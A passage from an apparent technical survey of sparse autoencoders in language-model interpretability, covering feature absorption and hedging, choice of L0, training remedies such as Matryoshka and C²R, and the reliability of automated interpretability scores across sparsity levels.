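Features can also merge without any hierarchy. For a red triangle, separate latents for "red" and "triangle" add 2 to the L1 penalty, while a single "red triangle" latent adds 1.41. Bussmann and colleagues call this feature composition. It requires a larger dictionary. Four colours and four shapes need eight latents if each has its own, but sixteen if every combination does. Extra latents let the autoencoder lower the penalty this way, which is one reason the distortions get worse with width.

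A strong enough penalty can also remove the specific features and keep only the general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analyse a family of features, such as kinds of fruit, whose directions share a common part of length 1 and each have a distinct part of length α. Suppose k members of the family are present at once and the penalty is λ per active latent. Using a latent for each member costs kλ and leaves no error. Using only the shared direction costs λ plus a squared error of α²k, which is cheaper once

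$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With two members present and α = 0.5, the switch happens at λ = 0.5, where both options have a total loss of 1. If only one member is ever present, the switch never happens, because a specific latent then incurs the same sparsity penalty as the general one and reconstructs better. Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, although here the general latent takes over from the specific ones. The formula compares only the two extremes, but real dictionaries can mix them. TopK SAEs trained on artificial data switched at about the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings, and in the other four they kept both the general latent and specific ones.

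### When too few latents can fire

Absorption leaves the reconstruction intact. A different distortion arises when the SAE cannot reconstruct everything. Training then reduces the error by mixing into the latents parts of other features that tend to occur with their own. David Chanin and colleagues described this in 2025 for SAEs with fewer latents than there are features, and called it feature hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that it also happens when an SAE has enough latents but its L0 is too low.

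Most of the experiments use BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a batch of tokens instead of the k largest on each token, so L0 is an average and can be a fraction. The smallest test has five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, for a true L0 of 2. One feature, A, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated.

An SAE trained with an L0 of 2 learned the five features exactly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained one with an L0 of 1.8, starting from the correct solution so that a poor starting point could not explain any errors, and training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the other four features each acquired a positive component of feature A, but no component of one another. When the correlations with A were −0.4 instead, the component was negative, and when the features were uncorrelated, the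 latents did not mix them. At an L0 below 1.7, the latents barely resembled the true features.

In language, most pairs of topics rarely occur together, so negative mixing could be widespread. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of Harry Potter, which would make no sense to anyone interpreting the latent's direction.

Their larger test has 50 features with random correlations, firing probabilities from 34.5% down to 5%, and a true L0 of 11. They trained SAEs with three values of L0:

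| L0 during training | What the SAE learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes features, and the latents for frequent features are especially distorted |
| 11 | All 50 features, exactly |
| 18 | Some latents mix features, but many are correct |

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73. An SAE with the 50 correct directions, also limited to an L0 of 5, had an error of 4.88. Training favors the trained SAE's incorrect dictionary because it reconstructs the data much better. The usual way to compare SAE designs is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower curve. When L0 is below its true value, this method ranks the correct dictionary below an incorrect one.

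Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error in this situation, so an arbitrarily small change to the dictionary can lower the error. Suppose features i and j are both present at strength 1, but only latent i can fire. The SAE then misses j entirely, so its squared error is 1. Tilting latent i towards j, by adding a tenth of j's direction and rescaling to length one, lowers the error on this input to 0.80. The tilt adds an error of about 0.01 on inputs where j is absent, and about 0.02 where both latents fire. The gain shrinks in proportion to the tilt, while the losses shrink with its square, so a small enough tilt always lowers the average error. This only requires that training sometimes excludes j's latent while j is present and i's latent fires, which must happen whenever an input has more active features than the number of latents the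 SAE allows to fire at once.

The proof assumes perpendicular features, identical encoder and decoder directions, and no offset. It predicts positive mixing even between uncorrelated features, but the five-feature experiment did not find this. Leaving out the offset is a likely reason for the difference. A trained SAE can use the offset to supply the average amount of a missing feature, so a latent only has to correct for the difference between that average and the feature's average when the latent fires.

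Whether L0 rises or falls during training also affects which features the SAE learns. In the 50-feature test, an SAE that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features, while one that started at 2 and rose to 11 kept many wrong ones. Recipes that raise λ gradually from a low value, such as Anthropic's, bring L0 down to its final value, which is the safer direction.

Raising L0 to the right value removes hedging in these tests, but it probably would not remove absorption. Hedging compensates for features that the SAE has too low an L0 to represent. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty even when the SAE reconstructs everything, and in the L1 test by Chanin and colleagues it appeared in an SAE with exactly as many latents as there were features.

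### Looking for the right L0 in a language model

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect test that uses the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of SAE decoder directions. If several latents contain a component of the same feature, their decoder directions become more similar. For example, two latents that each have a component of 0.3 along a shared feature, and are otherwise perpendicular, have a cosine similarity of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of 0. In the 50-feature test, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

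They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at a range of L0 values. They checked the diagnostic against over 100 classification tasks in which a probe may use only a few latents. In both models, decoder similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probing performance peaked near the same point. Most public SAEs for which they found a recorded L0 had values below 100, which they take as a sign that commonly used SAEs are too sparse.

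At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the similarity minimum was at an L0 near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. At still higher L0, JumpReLU did much better than BatchTopK at probing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold, whereas a trained BatchTopK SAE applies one threshold to all. At an L0 of 750, some latents in their BatchTopK SAE seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. If so, no single L0 would suit the whole dictionary.

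They also note that the diagnostic's minimum can be very broad, as at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, so it is better at ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low than at identifying the best one. It also agrees imperfectly with probing, especially at high L0. They recommend using it alongside probing when labelled data are available, and expect it to be most useful when they are not, for example in models of biology or chemistry.

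The probing results support a higher L0 but don't establish that the true value is 200. The letter latents of Chanin and colleagues performed best at an L0 of 25 to 100, but those tests used different SAEs, one latent at a time and only one kind of feature. A probe that combines several latents can still succeed at an L0 where each latent is somewhat mixed.

The study also did not test L1 SAEs. Its argument about reconstruction error does not depend on what keeps L0 low, so a strong L1 penalty should cause similar mixing. But L1 penalties also shrink activations, and the experiments do not show how the two effects combine. The most relevant result for dense latents is that setting L0 too low did the most damage to the latents for frequent features. A stronger L1 penalty could therefore keep a frequent feature in the dictionary but make its direction less accurate.

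### Remedies and their measured effects

Changing the width or sparsity of an SAE reduces absorption only partly, so several teams have changed the training objective. Bussmann and colleagues developed the Matryoshka SAE, which trains several nested dictionaries at once, each larger one containing all the latents of the smaller ones. Each dictionary must reconstruct the input on its own, and the loss sums their reconstruction errors.

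In the earlier example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" latent but nothing for "short". If the general latent doesn't fire on "short", the small dictionary misses both features, for a squared error of 2. If it fires, the error is 1. The full dictionary can reconstruct the word perfectly either way, so the sum of the errors is now lower when the general latent fires. On artificial data with a known hierarchy, an ordinary SAE showed absorption, while the general latents of a Matryoshka SAE fired whether or not a more specific feature was present.

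The hierarchy is only partly reliable. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* notes that the nested losses keep early latents general but do not ensure that the same useful latents reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level. The nested losses also increase the compute needed for training.

Jin and colleagues instead add a penalty called cross-sample consistency regularization (C²R), which compares activations across a batch of tokens. For each latent, it finds the other latent with the most similar decoder direction. It then takes the L2 norm of each of the two latents' activations over the batch and penalizes the total.

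A batch of four tokens shows why this discourages absorption. Let "starts with S" be present on all four and "short" on one, each at strength 1:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of the general latent | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Activations of the other latent | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| Total L1 cost | 5 | 4.41 |
| Sum of square roots | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1.73 + 1.41 = 3.15 |

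L1 favors absorption, while the new measure favors separate latents. For features of equal strength, this holds whenever the general feature occurs more than twice as often as the specific one. C²R also multiplies the penalty for each pair of latents by the squared cosine similarity of their directions, which keeps it from merging unrelated latents. This factor is 0 for the separate latents here and 0.5 for the absorbed pair. The theoretical guarantee depends on a similar condition on the two features' relative strength and frequency. Jin and colleagues found that this condition held for 88% of the absorption pairs they checked in trained SAEs.

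They compared these methods with OrtSAE, which directly penalizes similar decoder directions. All the SAEs had 65,536 latents, of which 100 were active on an average token, and all built on BatchTopK. The results below are averages of five training runs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Absorption rate | Latents per letter | Similarity to closest latent | Output preserved | Autointerp score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
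| BatchTopK | 19.1% | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.962 | 0.931 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 1.07 | 0.19 | 0.960 | 0.931 |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 1.06 | 0.10 | 0.962 | 0.930 |
| C²R | 6.6% | 1.04 | 0.10 | 0.963 | 0.931 |

"Latents per letter" measures splitting, and "output preserved" is 1 if the language model's predictions do not change when the SAE's reconstructions replace the model's activations. Matryoshka training removed about four fifths of the absorption, and C²R removed about two thirds. The confidence intervals of C²R and OrtSAE overlap, so the difference between them is uncertain. Jin and colleagues present C²R as the better compromise because Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct less accurately. However, the loss of accuracy in this comparison is only about 0.002, and there was no loss at layer 20 of the same model.

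The benefit carried over to larger models, though its size depends on how much absorption there is to begin with. On Llama 3 8B, C²R reduced the absorption rate from 14.7% to 4.1%, and Matryoshka training reduced it to 3.5%. On Qwen3 8B, the ordinary BatchTopK SAE had a rate of only 0.7%, which left little to reduce.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the architecture. Each specific latent has an assigned parent and can fire only if the parent does, so it cannot fire in the parent's place. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss also requires the upper levels to reconstruct the input without the lower ones. On GPT-2 small, with L0 between 32 and 80, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs, and less than TopK SAEs. They also reconstructed the activations better than either. Their main disadvantage is that they have many dead latents,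 because a latent assigned to an unsuitable parent may never fire.

Cao and colleagues also found that dense latents can produce a false hierarchy, because a latent that fires very often can look like a very general concept. Earlier methods treat one latent as the parent of another if it fires almost every time the other does. In one of Cao and colleagues' SAEs, a latent with no apparent meaning fired on 20% of tokens and met this condition for many specific, interpretable latents, even though its direction had little in common with theirs. The researchers therefore also require a parent's direction to align with the concept that the child latent represents.

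All of these comparisons on language models used SAEs from the TopK family, so the size of the benefit for L1 SAEs is unknown. They also show a weakness in the autointerp score, which researchers usually use to judge interpretability. It measures how well a language model can predict where a latent fires from a written description of it. In the comparison by Jin and colleagues, the score was about 0.93 for every method, while the absorption rate ranged from 3.6% to 19.1%. When they separately tested C²R without the part that restricts it to latents with similar directions, the autointerp score rose to 0.99, but the SAE preserved much less of the model's output (0.84 instead of 0.96).

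## How the interpretability of a latent is scored

Steven Bills and others at OpenAI devised the autointerp score in 2023 to test written descriptions of neurons. SAE researchers adopted it because large dictionaries hold millions of latents, too many for people to examine one by one. The score depends on the description as well as the latent, so a latent with a clear meaning can score badly if a language model describes it poorly.

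### From text to a score

Cunningham and colleagues scored their latents in four steps:

1. They ran the language model on 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and recorded the latent's activation on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. They took the 20 fragments with the highest activations and gave five of them to GPT-4, along with the activations. GPT-4 wrote a description.
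3. They gave GPT-3.5 the description and ten other fragments, five with high activations and five random ones, and asked it to predict the activation on each token.
4. They calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is the score.

In one dictionary, a latent that GPT-4 described as firing on the letter "W" and words beginning with it scored 0.55. A latent for legal terms and court cases scored 0.19. Another, for "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, slightly worse than guessing.

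An example with invented numbers shows what the correlation rewards. Suppose a latent fires strongly on "rain" and weakly on related words. GPT-4 sees only the strongest fragments and writes "mentions of rain". The scoring model then predicts activations for two new fragments, "heavy rain stopped" and "a wet umbrella":

| | heavy | rain | stopped | a | wet | umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
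| Actual activation | 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation over all six tokens is 0.88, even though the prediction misses three of the four firings. The strongest token dominates the result.

### Cheaper tests and their chance levels

Simulation, which means predicting an activation for every token, is expensive. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues introduced cheaper tests in which the scoring model only sorts examples into active and inactive. In detection, the model predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are highlighted, and the model predicts whether the latent fires on those tokens. They estimate that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 3.1 70B costs $600 to $700 with either test, compared with $3,600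 for the cheaper form of simulation.

To compare ways of writing descriptions, they tested each latent on 100 active and 100 inactive passages. They ranked the latent's firings by strength and took ten active passages from each tenth of the ranking, so weak firings counted as much as strong ones. Suppose the description is "mentions of rain", and the scoring model correctly identifies 60 of the 100 active passages but marks 5 of the inactive ones as active. Its accuracy is (60 + 95)/200 = 77.5%. If all the active passages came from the strongest tenth, it might identify 98 of them, and the same description would score 96.5%.

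Scores from different tests are not comparable, because guessing gives a different result in each:

| Test | Task | Score | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation on each token | Correlation | 0 |
| Detection | Decide whether the latent fires in a passage | Accuracy or AUROC | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether it fires on the highlighted tokens | Accuracy or AUROC | 0.5 |
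| Intruder test | Find the one passage in five where it does not fire | Accuracy | 0.2 |
| Human rating | Rate how well a description fits, from 1 to 4 | Average rating | No fixed level |

(AUROC is the probability that the scoring model rates a random active example above a random inactive one. The chance level of 0.5 for accuracy assumes equal numbers of both.)

Automated scores match human ratings only moderately well. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate descriptions of 81 latents against passages where the latents fired. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

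The intruder test needs no description of the latent. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, argue that people can understand a latent without being able to summarise it in a sentence. Their testers saw four passages in which a latent fires at similar strength and one in which it does not, with highlighted tokens in all five, and had to pick out the intruder. On 56 latents from TopK SAEs, human accuracy averaged 65%. A third of the latents scored above 80%, while one in seven scored below 30%, close to chance. The rank correlation between the human scores and those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.85, higher than for the tests based on descriptions, but here the people and the model did the same task, which makes agreement easier. The researchers served as the human testers.

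All these tests are based on the text in which a latent fires, so they can miss a latent whose meaning lies in its effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation but scored only 0.6 on detection.

### How the choice of examples affects dense latents

In a sample of 10 million tokens, a rare latent might fire 100 times, so its 20 strongest examples cover a fifth of its firings. A latent that fires on 30% of tokens fires three million times, so its 20 strongest examples cover less than 0.001%. A description based on those 20 examples may fit them and still not describe a typical firing.

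Showing weaker examples to the model that writes the description helps only partly. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on the strongest examples were specific but missed many weaker activations. Descriptions based on examples of all strengths covered more activations, but some were too broad to be meaningful.

Passages where a latent fires strongly can also look different from those where it fires weakly. Paulo and Belrose used a variant of the intruder test in which the same latent fires on all five passages, but at a different strength on the intruder. If latents only marked whether a single property was present, accuracy would be near the chance level of 20%. Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time when it was one of the weakest firings among four of the strongest, but did no better than chance when it was a strong firing among weak ones. A description can therefore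 fit a latent's strongest firings without fitting its weaker ones.

Detection has another problem with dense latents, because it needs passages in which the latent never fires. If a latent fired independently on 30% of tokens, only about one 32-token passage in 90,000 would contain no firing (0.7³² ≈ 0.00001). At 10%, 3.4% of passages would. Real firings cluster, so inactive passages are more common than this, but they are still unusual, and the scoring model may tell them apart by whatever makes them unusual. Fuzzing avoids this because it can compare active and inactive tokens within the same passage.

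The share of active examples in the test also affects what a score means. Suppose the rain latent fires in 2% of passages. In the balanced test above, 60 of the 65 passages the scoring model accepted (92%) were active. In 10,000 ordinary passages, with the same error rates, it would correctly accept 120 of the 200 active ones and wrongly accept 490 of the 9,800 others, so about 20% of the passages it accepted would be active. For a latent that fires in half of all passages, that share would stay at 92%. A rare latent and a frequent one can have the same balanced score, even though the description of the rare one is much less reliable on ordinary text.

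Using only random text would not solve this, because a model that always answered "inactive" would be right 98% of the time for the rain latent. Small random samples also usually contain no strong firings of rare latents. Cunningham and colleagues scored each latent on only 640 tokens, so they mixed random fragments with ones where the latent fired strongly. Scores were much lower with random fragments alone, though their latents still scored higher than neurons and other baselines.

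### Weighting scores by frequency

Researchers usually report the average score of a random sample of latents, in which each latent counts equally. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that this average can be misleading. An uninterpretable latent that fires constantly is a bigger problem than one that hardly ever fires, because people who inspect the active latents meet it far more often. Smith and colleagues propose weighting each latent's score by its firing frequency. With $s_i$ for the score of latent i, $p_i$ for its firing frequency and M for the number of latents, the two averages are

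$$S_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i, \qquad S_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i} = \frac{1}{L_0}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i s_i.$$

The first is the average over latents and the second is the average over firings.

Smith and colleagues illustrate the difference with an extreme case. In an SAE with N-dimensional inputs, N latents together fully reconstruct the input, and each of the others fires on one particular pair of words. The word-pair latents are easy to describe but contribute nothing to the reconstruction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of 100,000 latents fire on every token and score 0. The other 99,000 score 0.95, and on average one of them fires per token. The uniform average is then 0.94, while the weighted average is 0.95/1,001, or about 0.001.

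The gap between the uniform and weighted averages is smaller in a more realistic case, but it can still matter. Suppose an SAE has an L0 of 70, and a few dozen dense latents account for 20 of the 70 latents active on an average token. If the dense latents score 0.3 and the rest score 0.8, the uniform average is almost exactly 0.8, but the weighted average is (20 × 0.3 + 50 × 0.8)/70 ≈ 0.66.

Random samples of latents rarely include dense ones, so researchers who want the weighted average need to sample latents according to how often they activate, or score the dense ones separately.

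Smith and colleagues had a language model estimate a latent's highest activation in each passage, then used the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values as the latent's score. Scores were lower for latents that fired more often in SAEs at every sparsity level they tried, so the choice of how to average scores also affects comparisons between real SAEs.

If a dense latent splits into several rarer ones that divide up its firings and are just as hard to describe, the weighted average stays the same, because their frequencies add up to the original latent's frequency. Spreading the same uninterpretable activity over more latents therefore does not improve an SAE's weighted score.

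However, a latent that fires once in a million tokens hardly affects the weighted average, even if it detects something important. The average also gives the most weight to dense latents, whose strongest examples are the least representative. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both averages and caution that dense latents with low scores may represent something meaningful that researchers cannot yet interpret.

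### How repeatable the scores are

To find out how much scores depend on the procedure, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same latents several times, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They used roughly 250 latents from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Their main measure is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. It is 1 if every latent keeps its score, and about 0 if one latent's scores differ from each other as much as the scores of different latents do. They regard values below 0.5 as poor. Each cell gives the value for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B:

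| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text (four collections) | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random choice of active passages (five draws) | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model that writes the description (two models) | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description (original and three paraphrases) | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

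Simulation and detection scores hardly depend on how a description is worded, but they depend heavily on which passages the test includes. For one latent, five draws produced nearly identical descriptions, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Its detection score was 0.65 every time. The ten latents with the highest simulation scores on the Pile overlapped with the top ten on C4 less than they would by chance, although both are collections of general web text. Some latents may legitimately score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code because they are specific to one kind of text, but that can't explain the disagreement between the Pile and C4.

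Part of this instability comes from small tests. Detection used ten active and ten inactive passages per latent. If a description has a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points with 20 passages and about 3 with 200. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score over all latents ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. Independent errors would mostly cancel out in an average over more than 200 latents, so something that affected all of them probably also changed between draws. Scoring two SAEs in the same run would remove any such shift from the comparison, but it would remain when comparing scores from different papers.

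Van der Ben and colleagues compared BatchTopK, Matryoshka and L1 SAEs and found that, for every test and both models, the SAE design explained less of the variation than the choices in the procedure did. The direction of the differences between designs also varied from test to test. On Pythia-160M, the Matryoshka and L1 SAEs differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation but by only 0.01 on fuzzing.

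Fuzzing was the least reliable test when the wording changed, although it agreed best with human ratings in the study by Paulo and colleagues. Both results can hold because a test can rank latents sensibly on average even if each score is noisy. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with different draws before attributing a difference in scores to the SAEs.

### High scores from random networks

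A repeatable score could still fail to measure what researchers want to know. They can check this by scoring SAEs that have had little opportunity to learn the model's features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some of the SAE weights tied to random values (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. They scored 200 latents from each SAE, using 50 passages that activated the latent and 50 that did not. The average accuracy was 0.88 for the restricted BatchTopK SAE and 0.90 for the fully trained one.

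This comparison is weaker evidence about random directions than it seems. A direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point, so the restricted SAE could still learn a good deal. More importantly, the autointerp score depends only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and in this version the encoder was trained without restriction. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder directions at random values instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The autointerp score therefore depends on what the encoder has learned, but it is little evidence of whether a latent's decoder direction matches a feature of the model.

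A second check randomises the language model instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with randomised weights. The fuzzing scores were often close to those for the trained models, especially for larger models. In a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance.

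A random network represents a given token in a similar way each time, so an SAE can find latents that fire on one word or a few, which are easy to describe. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the random models they did not. A high score shows that a latent's firing is predictable, not that the latent captures something the model learned. A score that rewards narrow, single-word latents may also put dense latents at a disadvantage.

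A latent can also be scored against human annotations, without generated descriptions. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for SAEs trained on image models, using pictures that people labelled with attributes such as "striped belly". They measured how closely the images that activate a latent match the images with a given label. Large dictionaries can match some labels by chance, so they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE.

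The method can also match a label to a group of latents, which counts as active if any member fires. Groups matched the labels better than single latents did. An autointerp score tests each latent separately, so when a concept is spread over several latents, the score cannot show that together they cover the whole concept.

Klotz and colleagues then made pairs of images that differ in a single attribute and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off as expected. Of the measures they compared, only this test and the matching score reliably separated trained SAEs from untrained ones. Latents in larger dictionaries matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the image changes, so a good statistical match did not guarantee that a latent tracked the attribute itself. The approach requires a list of labelled concepts, so it cannot assess latents for concepts that nobody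 has labelled.

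## How interpretability scores change with sparsity

Early SAE papers compared latents with neurons, which shows whether an SAE helps. To measure how sparsity affects interpretability scores, researchers have to train several SAEs that differ only in λ or L0. Most such experiments date from 2025 and 2026, and few used a plain L1 penalty.

### L1 SAEs

Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 L1-trained latents from each layer of Pythia-70M's residual stream. For comparison, they scored the individual entries of the activation vector, random directions, and directions from principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and ICA finds directions whose strengths are as statistically independent as possible.

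In the early layers, the SAE latents scored far higher than the other methods, but the lead shrank in later layers. ICA did about as well in layer 4, and the SAE was barely ahead in the final layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that either SAEs or the scoring method may work less well in late layers. Latents there may respond to more complex patterns, and they are often best explained by their effect on the model's output, which the score doesn't measure. For example, one latent in the last layer fires on text inside parentheses and helps the model predict the closing parenthesis.

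Every SAE in this comparison had the same λ (0.00086), so the comparison does not show how scores change with the penalty. The most direct evidence comes from *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, in which Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B or Qwen2.5 3B. The SAEs covered five designs and six levels of L0, from about 50 to 820. Eighteen were L1 SAEs, with λ between 0.012 and 0.06. For each SAE, a language model scored 1,000 latents, and the reported score is the average of a random 100 of them.

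The L1 SAEs scored best at low L0, and their scores declined gradually as L0 rose. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs showed the same pattern. Since those designs have no L1 penalty, the higher scores probably come from having fewer active latents rather than from an effect specific to L1, such as shrinkage.

The scoring test itself may account for part of the decline. It uses 14 passages of 21 tokens for each latent: two with the strongest firings, two with weaker ones and ten chosen at random. The score is the share of passages that the language model correctly sorts into active and inactive. How many of the random passages are active depends on how often the latent fires:

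| | L0 of 50 | L0 of 820 |
|---|---|---|
| Average firing frequency | 0.3% | 5% |
| Random passages that contain a firing, if firings are independent | 6% | 66% |
| Score of a description that fits only the four chosen passages | 96% | 53% |

The last row assumes that the language model marks the four chosen passages as active and all ten random ones as inactive. At an L0 of 50 these answers are almost always right, but at 820 most of the random passages contain firings, so the model gets them wrong. The real effect is smaller, because firings cluster and the test ignores activations below 1% of the latent's maximum. A description that misses most firings should score low, but the same narrow description can still score well when the latent rarely fires, so the scores at L0 50 and L0 820 do not measure quite the same thing.

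### TopK SAEs

Gao and colleagues introduced several measures of latent quality for TopK SAEs and found that larger SAEs generally scored better. This result is about width, but width also affects how often latents fire. If k stays the same, doubling the number of latents halves the average latent's firing frequency.

*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) compared k = 32 with k = 128 on the detection test, using TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In both designs, the SAEs with k = 128 tended to score lower. The change in the test matters much less here because, with so many latents, the average latent fires on only 0.05% of tokens at k = 32 and 0.2% at k = 128. A random 21-token passage would therefore contain a firing about 1% and 4% of the time, respectively.

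They also trained a variant called HierarchicalTopK. Its loss averages the reconstruction errors from using only the strongest latent, the two strongest, and so on up to 128. Suppose three latents with perpendicular directions together reconstruct an activation vector exactly. If their activations are 3, 2 and 1, the squared errors with one, two and three latents are 5, 1 and 0, which average 2. If all three activations are equal and the vector has the same length, the errors are about 9.3, 4.7 and 0, which average 4.7. An ordinary TopK SAE with k = 3 has a loss of zero in both cases. The hierarchical loss favors the first case, in which one latent accounts for most of the vector's squared length.

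A higher L0 does not have to lower the average interpretability score. The HierarchicalTopK SAE scored almost the same with 128 active latents as with 32, and it reconstructed activations at least as well as SAEs trained separately for each k.

However, Balagansky and colleagues found that latents in this SAE tend to fire less often than those in ordinary SAEs. At the same L0, a few other latents must then fire more often, and an unweighted average would barely reflect them. A frequency-weighted score would show whether the improvement extends to the latents that are active on a typical token.

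### Adding a penalty without changing L0

In an L1 SAE, raising λ lowers L0 and penalizes each activation more heavily. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, separated these effects by adding a penalty to TopK SAEs, where k fixes the number of active latents. They used image models and trained SAEs with 8,192 latents at k = 32, 64 and 128.

The first penalty is an L1 penalty on the activations that TopK discards. Suppose k is 2 and four latents have values of 5, 4, 3.9 and 0. The third latent just misses the selection and does not affect the reconstruction, so ordinary TopK training puts no pressure on its value, and a slightly different image could bring it into the top two. The penalty pushes the 3.9 towards zero, which encourages latents to be either clearly active or clearly inactive. It does not shrink the selected activations. It also exempts latents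 that TopK selects for no image in the batch, because pushing those down would create dead latents.

They measured interpretability with the Monosemanticity Score, which is higher when the images that activate a latent most strongly resemble one another. It needs no written description. The table gives the average over latents, first without the penalty and then with it:

| Image model and dataset | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
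|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 0.498 → 0.526 | 0.464 → 0.505 | 0.424 → 0.444 |
| CLIP, Open Images | 0.416 → 0.445 | 0.386 → 0.424 | 0.360 → 0.393 |
| SigLIP2, ImageNet | 0.586 → 0.594 | 0.576 → 0.591 | 0.560 → 0.580 |
| SigLIP2, Open Images | 0.536 → 0.546 | 0.519 → 0.545 | 0.500 → 0.528 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.346 → 0.474 | 0.239 → 0.309 | 0.155 → 0.193 |
| ViT, Open Images | 0.189 → 0.290 | 0.129 → 0.217 | 0.091 → 0.151 |

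Without the penalty, the score fell as k rose in all six rows. Adding the penalty raised the score in all 18 cases and barely changed reconstruction quality. In five of the six rows, the SAE with k = 64 and the penalty scored higher than the one with k = 32 and no penalty. Jacquier and colleagues chose λ separately for each case to give the largest gain on validation images, but the scores improved over a wide range of λ.

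The second penalty is the L1 norm of the activations divided by their L2 norm. For four activations of 1, this ratio is 4/2 = 2, and for a single activation of any size it is 1. The penalty therefore falls when the activation is concentrated in fewer latents, but not when all the activations shrink by the same factor. It improved the score in all but two cases, usually by less than the first penalty did.

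These experiments show that sparsity pressure can make latents more selective even when L0 stays the same. They provide little evidence about the size of this effect in an ordinary L1 SAE, where the penalty also shrinks the activations the SAE uses.

A second measure in the study, class purity, illustrates why scores tend to fall as L0 rises. It is the share of the images activating a latent that belong to the most common class among them. Each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes makes up 0.1% of the validation images. At k = 128, the average latent fires on 1.6% of images, so a latent with that frequency can have a purity of at most 0.1/1.6 ≈ 6%, however clear its meaning. At k = 32, the corresponding limit is 26%. The measured averages for CLIP were 10% at k = 128 and 22% at k = 32. The average can exceed the limit because many latents fire less often than the average latent. A latent for "animals"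 would have low purity even if it fired on every image of an animal and no others. Any score that rewards narrow latents will favor sparser SAEs in the same way.

### Latents that fire often

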